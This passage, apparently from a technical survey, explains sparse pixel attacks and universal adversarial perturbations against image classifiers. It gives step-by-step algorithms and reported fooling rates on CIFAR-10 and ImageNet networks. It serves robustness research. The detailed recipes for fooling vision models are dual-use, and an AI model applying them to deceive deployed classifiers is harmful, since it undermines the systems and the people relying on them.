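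Their adaptation of the saliency map attack, oddly, worked better with rough gradients estimated from the network's outputs than with exact ones. The rough gradients cut accuracy to 50.4% and 55.2%, while the exact gradients cut it to only 57.4% and 60.4%. The exact version built up a single set of 50 pixels, whereas the rough version tried a fresh set after every ten queries and checked whether the label had changed. Checking many imperfect guesses probably helped more than having an accurate gradient.

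Blind swaps can work on an image with 50,176 pixels because the search may only need to find any 50 of the best few thousand inputs, not the best 50. Croce and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose inputs are all either 0 or 1, with one swap at a time. Their formula implies that finding 50 of the best 5,000 inputs takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average, while testing every input separately would take about 50,000.

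### A smooth count

The number of changed values is hard to minimize with gradients because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the smallest change and then stays flat. The attack σ-zero replaces it with a smooth function. A change of x in one colour value, on the 0–1 scale, adds

x² / (x² + σ)

to the count, with σ = 0.001. A change of one level out of 255 counts as 0.015, a change of eight levels as about 0.5, and a change of half the range as 0.996. The total is close to the true count when the changes are large, but it has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

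Cinà and colleagues add this total, divided by the number of values in the image, to a loss that depends on the margin. While the network classifies the image correctly, that loss is at least 1 and the attack mostly lowers the margin. Once the network is wrong, the loss is zero and only the total is left to minimize, so the attack removes changes until the label flips back. It repeats this process, usually for 1,000 steps, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

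In tests that used only the smooth count, the attack spread small changes over every value in the image. σ-zero therefore erases all changes below a threshold after each gradient step. The threshold starts at 0.3, or about 76 levels. It rises slightly whenever the image is misclassified, which forces the attack to change fewer values, and falls otherwise.

On an ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero's median perturbation changed 5 of 150,528 colour values. Its success rate was 82.6% with at most 24 values changed and 95.9% with at most 50. σ-zero returns an empty perturbation for an image that the network already misclassifies, so any such images in the test set would have lowered the median. The closest competitor had a median of 7 and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero.

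σ-zero treats the three colours of a pixel separately, so it does not favour changing one pixel fully over changing one colour value in each of three pixels. Heshmati and colleagues use a different smooth function, 1 − exp(−s / 2σ²), where s can be the sum of the squared changes to all three colours. A pixel then counts once, however many of its colours change. The same formula can also count larger blocks of neighbouring pixels.

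### Scores for pixels, and an ensemble

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) separates the choice of which pixels to change from the choice of how to change their colours. The attack stores a colour change and a score for every pixel, and applies the colour changes only at the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it updates the colour changes using the sign of the gradient, as the fast gradient sign method does, and moves the scores along their own gradient.

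Small changes in the scores usually leave the top k the same, so the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. Sparse-PGD instead computes the gradient as if each pixel switched on gradually, as a smooth function of its score. Even so, the top k tend to stop changing. If they stay the same for three steps in a row and the attack hasn't succeeded, the program draws new random scores for all pixels.

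The attack has two variants. The "projected" variant updates the colours of only the k selected pixels. The "unprojected" variant updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel selected later already has a colour adjusted by earlier gradient steps. Both variants move to the new image after every step, without checking whether the step reduced the loss.

Zhong and Liu found that different attacks failed on different networks, so they combined three in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, then projected sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations and only on images the network still classifies correctly. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail.

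A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 93.9%. With a budget of 20 pixels, about 2% of the image, SparseFool reduced its accuracy to 17.5%, CornerSearch to 1.2% and PGD₀ to 0.4%. Sparse-RS and both variants of sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.0%, so this budget is too large to tell the best attacks apart on such a network.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

The preprint *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes all these attacks as local searches that repeatedly propose a new image and use a rule to accept or reject it. Sparse-RS proposes images without using the gradient and accepts only improvements, while Sparse-PGD uses the gradient and accepts every proposal. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) uses the gradient to propose images but accepts only improvements.

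In the formulas below, colours run from 0 to 1, xᵢ꜀ is the original value of colour c in pixel i, vᵢ꜀ is the change to it, and gᵢ꜀ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with that value. The attack tries to lower this loss. Near the decision boundary it equals the margin. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick k random pixels and give them random colours. Compute the margin and the gradient, and start an empty "tabu list" of pixels that the search has recently tried.
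2. Stop if the margin is negative or the steps have run out.
3. Set q, the number of pixels to swap. It starts at 80% of k and halves at fixed points in the search, but never falls below one.
4. Give each unchanged pixel an add score, the predicted benefit of changing it to its best colour: Φᵢ = Σ꜀ max(−gᵢ꜀(1 − xᵢ꜀), gᵢ꜀xᵢ꜀).
5. Give each changed pixel a drop score, the predicted benefit that its current colour provides: κⱼ = −Σ꜀ gⱼ꜀vⱼ꜀.
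6. If fewer than q changed pixels or fewer than q unchanged pixels are off the tabu list, empty the list.
7. Draw q unchanged pixels that are not on the list, with probabilities proportional to exp(z/4), where z is the add score after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1.
8. Draw q changed pixels that are not on the list, with probabilities proportional to exp(z), where z is the rescaled negative of the drop score. The pixels that seem to contribute least are the likeliest to go.
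9. Put all the drawn pixels on the tabu list.
10. Restore the dropped pixels to their original colours. In each added pixel, set a colour value to 1 if its gradient is negative and to 0 otherwise.
11. Run the network on the new image and compute its margin and gradient.
12. If the new margin is lower, keep the new image and empty the tabu list. Otherwise keep the old image and its gradient. Return to step 2.

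Suppose a pixel has the colours (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the loss gradient at that pixel is (−2, 1, 0.5). Raising red to 1 should lower the loss by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and setting green and blue to 0 should lower it by another 0.6 and 0.45. The add score is the sum of these, 2.65. If the search picks this pixel, the pixel becomes pure red.

The divisors in steps 7 and 8 are "temperatures", which control how closely the search follows a ranking. A pixel two standard deviations above the mean is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at temperature 1, but only 1.6 times as likely at temperature 4. GRS follows the ranking for additions loosely because gradients often predict a new pixel's effect badly. The tabu list prevents GRS from repeatedly proposing the same few pixels while the gradient stays the same.

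Each step requires a forward pass through the network to get the scores and a backward pass to get the gradient. The preprint counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so 10,000 steps take as much compute as 30,000 forward passes. The full ensemble can use as much as 70,000 forward passes.

### How many pixels an ordinary network withstands

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the following robust accuracies for two networks with ordinary training, a PreAct variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The sparse-PGD column shows results for the better of its two variants.

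| Network | Pixel budget | Share of image | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.04% | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

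Changing ten well-chosen pixels is enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network on almost every test image, and changing 50 pixels, or about 0.1% of the image, is nearly as effective on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy falls steeply as the attacks change more pixels. With three pixels, an earlier version of GRS reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 21.8%. The one-pixel attacks of Su and colleagues left accuracy at roughly 56% to 66% on the original CIFAR-10 test images, though they used a different search and attacked older networks.

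The GRS figures are white-box results from a single preprint. They are based on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, so chance alone could shift the 6.0% by about one percentage point either way. The search is also random, and over three runs with 50 pixels on ImageNet, GRS left an average of 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

On ordinary networks, GRS is faster than the ensemble but not stronger. The differences in strength in the table could be due to chance, except at 100 pixels, where the ensemble is significantly stronger. One of the three GRS runs at 50 pixels was also significantly weaker than the ensemble. With five pixels on CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 seconds per 1,000 images, while the ensemble's three attacks took an estimated 527 seconds in total when each ran on all images. GRS was significantly stronger only against adversarially trained networks.

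Attackers do almost as well on these networks without access to the gradients. Sparse-RS, which uses only the outputs, left 6.8% of images correctly classified after changing five pixels, less than one percentage point more than GRS. With 50 pixels on ImageNet, it left 5.3%, close to the 4.2% that Croce and colleagues found on a ResNet-50 years earlier, so the preprint isn't the only evidence that changing 0.1% of the pixels is usually enough.

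The true robust accuracies are lower still. If an image counts as broken when either the ensemble or GRS succeeds, robust accuracy drops to 5.0% for five pixels, and from about 17% to 15.0% for 20 pixels on ImageNet.

Older attacks did much worse in this comparison. With five pixels, PGD₀ left 23.5% and σ-zero 26.7%. The test puts σ-zero at a disadvantage because it minimizes the number of changed colour values, while the preprint limited the number of changed pixels. When Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with a budget of 100 colour values, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, sparse-PGD on 95.4% and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. They allowed 1,000 steps, or 2,000 queries for Sparse-RS, far fewer than in the preprint. The ranking of the attacks thus depends on the computing budget and on whether pixels or colour values are counted.

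### Why it pays to reject bad steps

The preprint uses a simple model to show what can happen when an attack accepts every step. In the model, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and each of these lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. The gradient contains no information about which pixels help.

An attack that accepts every step then effectively tests one random set of 20 pixels after another. The chance that ten particular pixels are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)¹⁰, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten pixels out of 20. Multiplying these shows that a set succeeds with a probability of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about one success in 70 million steps. The exact probability in the same model is lower, about one in 250 million.

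Now let the attack swap one pixel at a time and keep only improvements. If its set contains j helpful pixels, a swap improves it when the dropped pixel is one of the 20 − j unhelpful ones and the added pixel is one of the 50 − j helpful ones still outside. The chance of this is

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

Finding the first helpful pixel takes 20.1 steps on average, and finding the tenth takes 44.5. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps on average. The attack keeps each helpful pixel it finds, so it never has to find ten at once. The calculation extends the one Croce and colleagues made for Sparse-RS, and becomes identical to it if all k pixels have to be helpful.

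The model assumes that the effect of a swap is the sum of the effects of the addition and the removal, and this was nearly true on the CIFAR-10 network, with a correlation of 0.95. The model also assumes that the gradient is useless, which is much less realistic for ordinary networks. On these, sparse-PGD accepts every step and still breaks more than 90% of images with five pixels, and it beats Sparse-RS with 50 or 100 pixels on ImageNet. The ratio between 300 steps and 70 million therefore describes an extreme case and does not predict how much slower such attacks are in practice.

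The researchers tested the size of the effect directly by changing GRS so that it accepted every step. Robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the CIFAR-10 network with five pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on the ImageNet network with 50 pixels. Removing the gradient had a much smaller effect. On the CIFAR-10 network, the earlier version of GRS left robust accuracy at 5.8%, compared with 7.1% when it chose both pixels and colours at random but still rejected bad steps.

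## The first universal perturbations

One-pixel and few-pixel attacks require a new search for every image. A universal perturbation requires only one search, after which the attacker adds the same numbers to each new image without running the network again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were the first to compute such perturbations, in 2016. Their released code includes ready-made perturbations for ImageNet networks, so others can skip the search.

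### Two conditions

Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x. A vector v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.
2. For a random natural image x, k(x + v) ≠ k(x) with probability at least 1 − δ.

ξ limits the size of the perturbation in whichever norm the attacker chooses, and δ is the largest share of images that may keep their labels. For example, with the ℓ∞ norm, ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, no colour value may change by more than 10 levels, and at least 80% of labels must change. "Universal" refers to images, not to networks, and whether a perturbation counts as universal depends on ξ and δ. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) therefore suggests "(δ, η)-universal" as a more exact name, where η is the size limit.

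Researchers cannot check the second condition on all natural images, so they compute v on one sample and estimate its fooling rate on another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ to 10 for the ℓ∞ norm and to 2,000 for the ℓ2 norm. Each is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average ImageNet image, which is roughly 250 for ℓ∞ and 50,000 for ℓ2. The limit of 10 levels became the usual test setting, and *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) still uses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the perturbations "quasi-imperceptible" and support this with example pictures, but they did not test it on viewers.

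These perturbations are small compared with the images themselves, but much larger than perturbations made for a single image. DeepFool's perturbations for single ImageNet photographs had lengths of very roughly 100 to 135, so a universal perturbation of length 2,000 is about 15 to 20 times as long. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar comparison in the ℓ∞ norm. Perturbations computed separately for each ImageNet photograph often need only 2 levels to do serious damage, while universal perturbations typically use 10.

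### The algorithm

The algorithm needs a sample X of images, the network, and values for ξ and δ. It builds v up from many small steps:

1. Set v to zero.
2. Take the next image xᵢ in X. If adding v already changes its label, go on to the next image.
3. If not, find the shortest extra step Δvᵢ that makes the label of xᵢ + v + Δvᵢ differ from the label of xᵢ. DeepFool supplies an approximate answer.
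4. Add Δvᵢ to v.
5. If v is now larger than ξ allows, replace it with the nearest vector that is within the limit. For the ℓ2 norm, this means shrinking v to length ξ. For the ℓ∞ norm, it means clipping every entry of v to the range from −ξ to ξ.
6. After the last image, compute the share of images in X whose label v changes. Stop if the share has passed 1 − δ. Otherwise go through X again.

Step 5 is called projection. Step 3 measures length with the ℓ2 norm even when the limit is on the ℓ∞ norm, so in that case the algorithm doesn't choose the smallest step in the ℓ∞ norm. Weng and colleagues write step 3 as a single linear step instead of a full run of DeepFool. If the boundary is curved, a single step can fall short of it, but the algorithm tries the image again in the next pass.

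The algorithm computes each step from only one image. It does not check whether the step, or the projection after it, undoes label changes that v had already caused. The method can therefore work only if the steps for different images reinforce one another more than they cancel.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that the algorithm is also slow, because it processes one image at a time using DeepFool, one of the slower attacks. Shafahi and colleagues ran the original code for ten passes over 5,000 images, which took 2.7 hours for GoogLeNet and 1.7 hours for VGG-16, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

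### A worked example

Suppose that each image has only two values, so that v = (v₁, v₂), and that X contains three images. The perturbation changes the label of image A when v₁ ≥ 1, of image B when v₂ ≥ 1, and of image C when v₁ + v₂ ≥ 2. The table shows one pass of the algorithm under each of two ℓ2 limits.

| | Limit 1.5 | Limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After image A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
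| After image B | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85) |
| After image C | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85) |
| Labels changed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The shortest step for A is (1, 0) and the shortest step for B is (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), has length √2 ≈ 1.41, which is within the limit of 1.5, so the algorithm doesn't need to project it. The sum also changes C's label, so the algorithm skips C and stops.

With a limit of 1.2, the vector (1, 1) is too long, so projection multiplies it by 1.2/1.41. This gives about (0.85, 0.85) and undoes both changes. For C, the entries now add up to 1.70, and the shortest step adds 0.15 to each. That step brings v back to (1, 1), and projection shrinks it to (0.85, 0.85) again.

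The final vector changes no labels. The algorithm had reached (1, 0) after its first step, which would change one label, but then moved away from it. Changing one label is the best possible result, because changing C's label, or any two labels, requires a length of at least 1.41.

Further passes don't help. The vector soon settles into a cycle that ends each pass near (0.81, 0.89), and no label changes at any point in the cycle. If the target were one label in three, the algorithm would run forever. Shafahi and colleagues note more generally that its outer loop "is not guaranteed to converge". A program can limit the number of passes and keep the best vector it has found, but it will still miss (1, 0) if it measures the fooling rate only at the end of each pass.

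Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say they aim to find a perturbation that is small enough and fools enough images, and they don't claim to find the best one. Whether their algorithm achieves this aim in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### Fooling rates on six networks

For the main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class. They added each perturbation to all 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. They tested six convolutional networks, from CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, to ResNet-152, which has 152 layers.

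| Network | ℓ∞ limit 10, images used | ℓ∞ limit 10, unseen images | ℓ2 limit 2,000, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The ℓ∞ fooling rates on unseen images range from 77.8% to 93.7%. They are within 1.9 percentage points of the rates on the images the algorithm used, so the perturbations did not merely fit that sample. The perturbation for GoogLeNet also changed the labels of photographs the researchers took with a mobile phone.

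The ℓ∞ rates for the two large VGG networks look low beside their ℓ2 rates. A perturbation of length 2,000 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by only about 5 levels, while the ℓ∞ limit allows changes of 10 levels everywhere and a total length of up to 3,880. The ℓ2 limit does allow larger changes in a few places, which may help, but the algorithm may also have found poor solutions under the ℓ∞ limit.

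Later results favour the second explanation. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) used a different method with the same ℓ∞ limit of 10 and reported fooling rates of 98.0% on VGG-16 and 97.2% on VGG-19, from only 1,000 images. It used other copies of the networks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 20 points. The original rates are therefore lower bounds on how many labels one perturbation can change. They may also depend on the stopping rule, because the original algorithm halts once it reaches its target, and the original paper does not give δ for these runs.

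### Changed labels and wrong labels

The fooling rate measures how often a perturbation changes the label, so it rises even when the perturbation corrects a wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues give this as the reason the measure had become uncommon by the time they wrote, although papers on universal perturbations still report it.

The fooling rate sets an upper limit on robust accuracy. Images that stay correctly classified keep their predicted labels, so their share can be at most 100% minus the fooling rate. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 6.3% for VGG-F and 22.2% for VGG-19.

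Shafahi and colleagues ran the original code and measured accuracy on the perturbed validation images. It fell from 69.7% to 40.7% for GoogLeNet and from 70.9% to 36.0% for VGG-16. These losses are large but much smaller than the original fooling rates imply. If the perturbation had changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's labels, at most 21.1% of the images could have stayed correct. To reach 40.7%, it would have had to correct the labels of another 19.6% of the images, about two thirds of those GoogLeNet had originally misclassified. That is not believable, so the perturbations in the rerun must have been considerably weaker than the original ones.

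The rerun used 5,000 images instead of 10,000 and stopped after ten passes. The smaller sample probably explains part of the difference. The original paper does not report accuracy under attack, so the two sets of results do not show how far accuracy falls at the algorithm's published fooling rates.

Shafahi and colleagues also tried the algorithm on small images, again with 5,000 training examples and ten passes. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels, it cut a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 20.0%. On MNIST it cut accuracy from 99.3% to 24.9%, but this took a limit of 76.5 levels, or 30% of the full range, and a perturbation that large is easy to see.

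### How many images the algorithm needs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the GoogLeNet experiment with smaller samples. A perturbation computed from 500 images changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no image in the sample. With 2,000 images the fooling rate was about 50%, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, and with 10,000 it was 78.9%.

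An attacker can thus start with a tiny fraction of the 1.2 million training images, but the original algorithm has a much lower fooling rate when the sample is small. This drop is mostly due to the algorithm. Ye and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 87.9% on GoogLeNet with 32 images, which they randomly rotated and mirrored to make the sample more varied.

### Transfer to other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then added each network's perturbation to the images and tested the other five networks on the results. In the table, the rows list the networks used to compute the perturbations, and the columns list the networks attacked. All the perturbations have an ℓ∞ limit of 10.

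| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | – | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | – | 57.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | – | 74.0% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | – | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | – | 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 45.5% | – |

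When a perturbation computed for one network is applied to another, the fooling rate ranges from 39.2% to 74.0%, with an average of 52%. The four rates above 70% all come from two pairs of networks with similar designs, VGG-F with CaffeNet and VGG-16 with VGG-19. The highest rate among the other pairs is 64.0%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on every other network, and from this they conclude that adding it to a new image will probably fool an unknown network. This holds only weakly, since the rate on GoogLeNet was 53.6%, and that figure includes images the network had already misclassified. VGG-16 would have been a better choice, with a lowest rate of 55.8% and a slightly higher average.

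The test was also limited to six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so the table doesn't show how well the perturbations work on a network with a very different structure or different training data. Ye and colleagues later included three vision transformers among their targets. Their perturbations from six convolutional networks changed 13% to 32% of the transformers' labels, compared with 39% to 96% when the target was another convolutional network.

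### Many perturbations for one network

The algorithm's result depends on the order of the images, because each step starts from the vector built in earlier steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet, each from a different shuffle of the sample. They compared each pair by the normalized inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine never exceeded 0.1, so every angle was at least 84 degrees.

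They take this as proof of diversity, though they also say that the five show a similar pattern. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) disagree in *NAG*, reporting that repeated runs of the algorithm with a different image order or starting point give perturbations that are "not very different".

Part of the disagreement may come from what the inner product measures. It compares two pictures value by value, so two copies of the same fine texture can look identical and still be nearly perpendicular if one is shifted by a few pixels. An inner product close to 0.1 is also much larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√150,528 ≈ 0.003. The low values do mean that GoogLeNet has more than one direction of weakness, but they don't show that the five perturbations work in different ways.

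### A few labels attract most images

To see which labels GoogLeNet gave to perturbed images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one point for each label and an arrow from label i to label j if most images of class i received label j after the perturbation. The graph had separate groups, and within each group nearly all the arrows pointed to the same label, which they call a dominant label.

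Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show two groups in detail. One contains mostly household objects, such as a wardrobe, a pillow, a refrigerator and a television. The other mixes the great grey owl, the platypus and the leopard with a digital clock, a slide rule and a space shuttle, so images that end up with the same wrong label need not look alike.

The algorithm is not designed to favour any label, since DeepFool moves each image towards the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. They state this more firmly on their conference poster, as "high volume classification regions", but they did not measure the volume of any region.

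A small reproduction, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), also found a few labels that many perturbed images received, using a different photo dataset, VOC2012. The new label was often in the same broad category as the original, such as when a cat was labeled a dog.

The original graph records only the most common destination for each class, so it does not show what share of all images a dominant label receives. Ye and colleagues measured this share for their own perturbations. On nine networks, the most common label received between 35% and 93% of all perturbed images, compared with about 0.1% for a typical label before the attack. This label was "brain coral" for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Ye and colleagues also gave each network the perturbation alone as an input image, and every network assigned it the label it gave most often to the perturbed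 images.

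## Other ways to compute universal perturbations

The original algorithm needs thousands of images, access to the network's gradients, and time to run DeepFool on one image after another. Later methods remove one or more of these requirements. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 levels, and fooling rates are measured on the 50,000 validation images.

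### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary optimisation problem. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower its average loss over many images. Their attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the perturbation v to raise the same average:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

The usual loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. For example, one perturbation might raise the loss of a single image to 100 and leave nine others near zero, while another raises the loss of eight of the ten images to 5. The averages are 10 and 4, so maximising the average loss favours the first perturbation, which fools only one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a value β.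 With β = 9, the first average drops to 0.9 and the second stays at 4. At a loss of 9, the correct class has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so the image is already misclassified. Images whose loss is above the cap no longer affect the gradient.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Set v to zero.
2. Add v to every image in a small batch and compute the gradient of the average capped loss with respect to v.
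3. Move every entry of v by one level in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip v to the range from −10 to 10.
5. Continue with the next batch, and go through the whole sample several times.

Taking the sign in step 3 makes the attack much stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8 levels, accuracy fell to 42.6% with plain gradient steps and to 13.8% with sign steps. Adam and an optimiser with momentum did about as well as sign steps.

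On ImageNet, with 5,000 images and ten passes, the new attack reduced accuracy to 19.8% on GoogLeNet and 22.5% on VGG-16. Under the same conditions, the original algorithm reduced it to about 41% and 36%. The new attack took 8 minutes on GoogLeNet, 20 times faster than the original, and 16 minutes on VGG-16, 6 times faster.

Shafahi and colleagues report accuracies, but *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports fooling rates for the attack. With 10,000 images, these were 93.5% on VGG-16 and 90.8% on ResNet-152. The attack works less well with small samples, and with 500 images the rate on ResNet-152 fell to 23.4%.

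### Adding gradients before taking the sign

The sign of a gradient discards its size, which causes trouble when gradients vary from batch to batch. Liu and colleagues give an example with four entries of two successive gradients:

(−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01).

Their signs are (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), which add up to (0, 2, 2, 0). The first and last entries of v return to their starting values, although they had the largest gradients. If the attacker adds the gradients before taking signs, the sum is (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), and all four entries move up.

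Larger batches also make the gradients steadier. But Liu and colleagues found that very large batches produced perturbations that worked less well overall on the five networks they tested, and they attribute this to poor local optima. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), uses small batches to explore and combines the results. For VGG-16, one update works as follows:

1. Take 250 images and make a temporary copy of v.
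2. Draw 10 of these images at random, compute the gradient at the temporary copy, and add this gradient to a running total.
3. Move the copy by one sign step and clip it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 gradients in the total.
5. Discard the copy, move the real v by one step in the direction of the total's sign, and clip it.

Each image contributes about four times to an update, so SGA computes far more gradients than the simpler attack. To check whether this explained the gain, Liu and colleagues kept the temporary copy as the new v instead of using the total. This variant computed as many gradients but did much worse.

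With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, SGA reached a fooling rate of 98.4% on VGG-16 and 94.0% on ResNet-152. The simpler attack reached 97.4% and 92.8% with momentum, so aggregation added only about one percentage point on the network under attack. Aggregation helped much more with small samples. With 500 images and no momentum, SGA averaged 78.6% over five networks, compared with 63.0% for the simpler attack, although SGA reached only 52.1% on ResNet-152.

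### Changing the network during the attack

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents DM-UAP, a method that deliberately makes the problem harder. Before each update of v, it changes both the network and the images so that the network classifies the images more confidently. The perturbation must then overcome this extra confidence, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to rely less on the details of one network or sample.

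For each batch of 125 images, the program:

1. takes ten steps that change the network's weights to lower the loss on the unaltered images, staying within a fixed distance of the original weights
2. takes ten steps that change the images to lower the loss further, again within a fixed distance
3. adds v to the changed images and updates v with Adam to raise the changed network's loss
4. clips v and restores the original weights and images.

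The two permitted distances start small and grow with every pass. Swapping the first two steps, so that the program changed the images first, weakened the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that the network should adapt only to natural images.

DM-UAP's advantage is clear when few images are available. With 500 images, its fooling rates on the five attacked networks averaged 92.3%, compared with 77.9% for SGA. On ResNet-152 the rates were 83.9% and 43.0%. The average gain reported in the abstract, which includes transfer to other networks, is 12.1 percentage points over "the state-of-the-art approach", meaning SGA. However, the gain is 9.7 points over the strongest rival in that test, AT-UAP, a 2022 method that changes the images but not the weights.

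With 10,000 images the advantage disappears. DM-UAP averages 95.92% over the five networks. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 94.98% from their own run of SGA, but Liu and colleagues had already published 95.93% for SGA with momentum. DM-UAP is also slower. On VGG-16 it takes 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 1 hour 29 minutes for SGA and 28 minutes for the simple attack.

### Singular vectors from a handful of images

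In 2018, Khrulkov and Oseledets published a method that needs only a few images. It looks for the perturbation that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, instead of trying to raise the loss.

Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the layer computes for image x. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each of these numbers changes with each value in the image. For a small perturbation, the layer's output changes by approximately J(x)v. The method looks for the v of length 1 that maximises the total squared change over the sample,

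S(v) = Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)v‖².

If one stacks the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix, the answer is that matrix's leading singular vector, the direction that the matrix stretches most. The power method finds it by repetition:

1. Choose a random v of length 1.
2. For each image, compute J(xᵢ)v, the change in the layer.
3. Multiply each result by the transpose of J(xᵢ) and add up the products.
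4. Divide the sum by its length to get the new v.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until v settles, then scale it up to the size limit.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the part with the largest singular value soon dominates. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2 and v starts with equal parts of both, the ratio of the first part to the second grows by a factor of 9/4 per round and exceeds 50 after five rounds.

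The program doesn't have to store a Jacobian, which would have 15 billion entries for a layer with 100,000 outputs. It can compute the product in step 2 as a derivative in the direction v, and the product in step 3 by backpropagation, which also computes gradients in training. For an ℓ∞ limit, step 4 takes the sign of every entry instead of dividing by the length. S then never falls from one round to the next, but the search can stop at a local maximum.

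Liu and colleagues list fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16 and 60% on VGG-19 for this method. The rates are low because the objective, S(v), is the same for v and −v and does not depend on the labels. The method therefore finds a direction to which the layer is sensitive without checking whether moving that way changes the prediction. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows.

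Gradient methods have since done better with small samples. DM-UAP reached 96.8% on VGG-16 with 500 images, and Ye and colleagues' method worked well on GoogLeNet with only 32.

### No images at all

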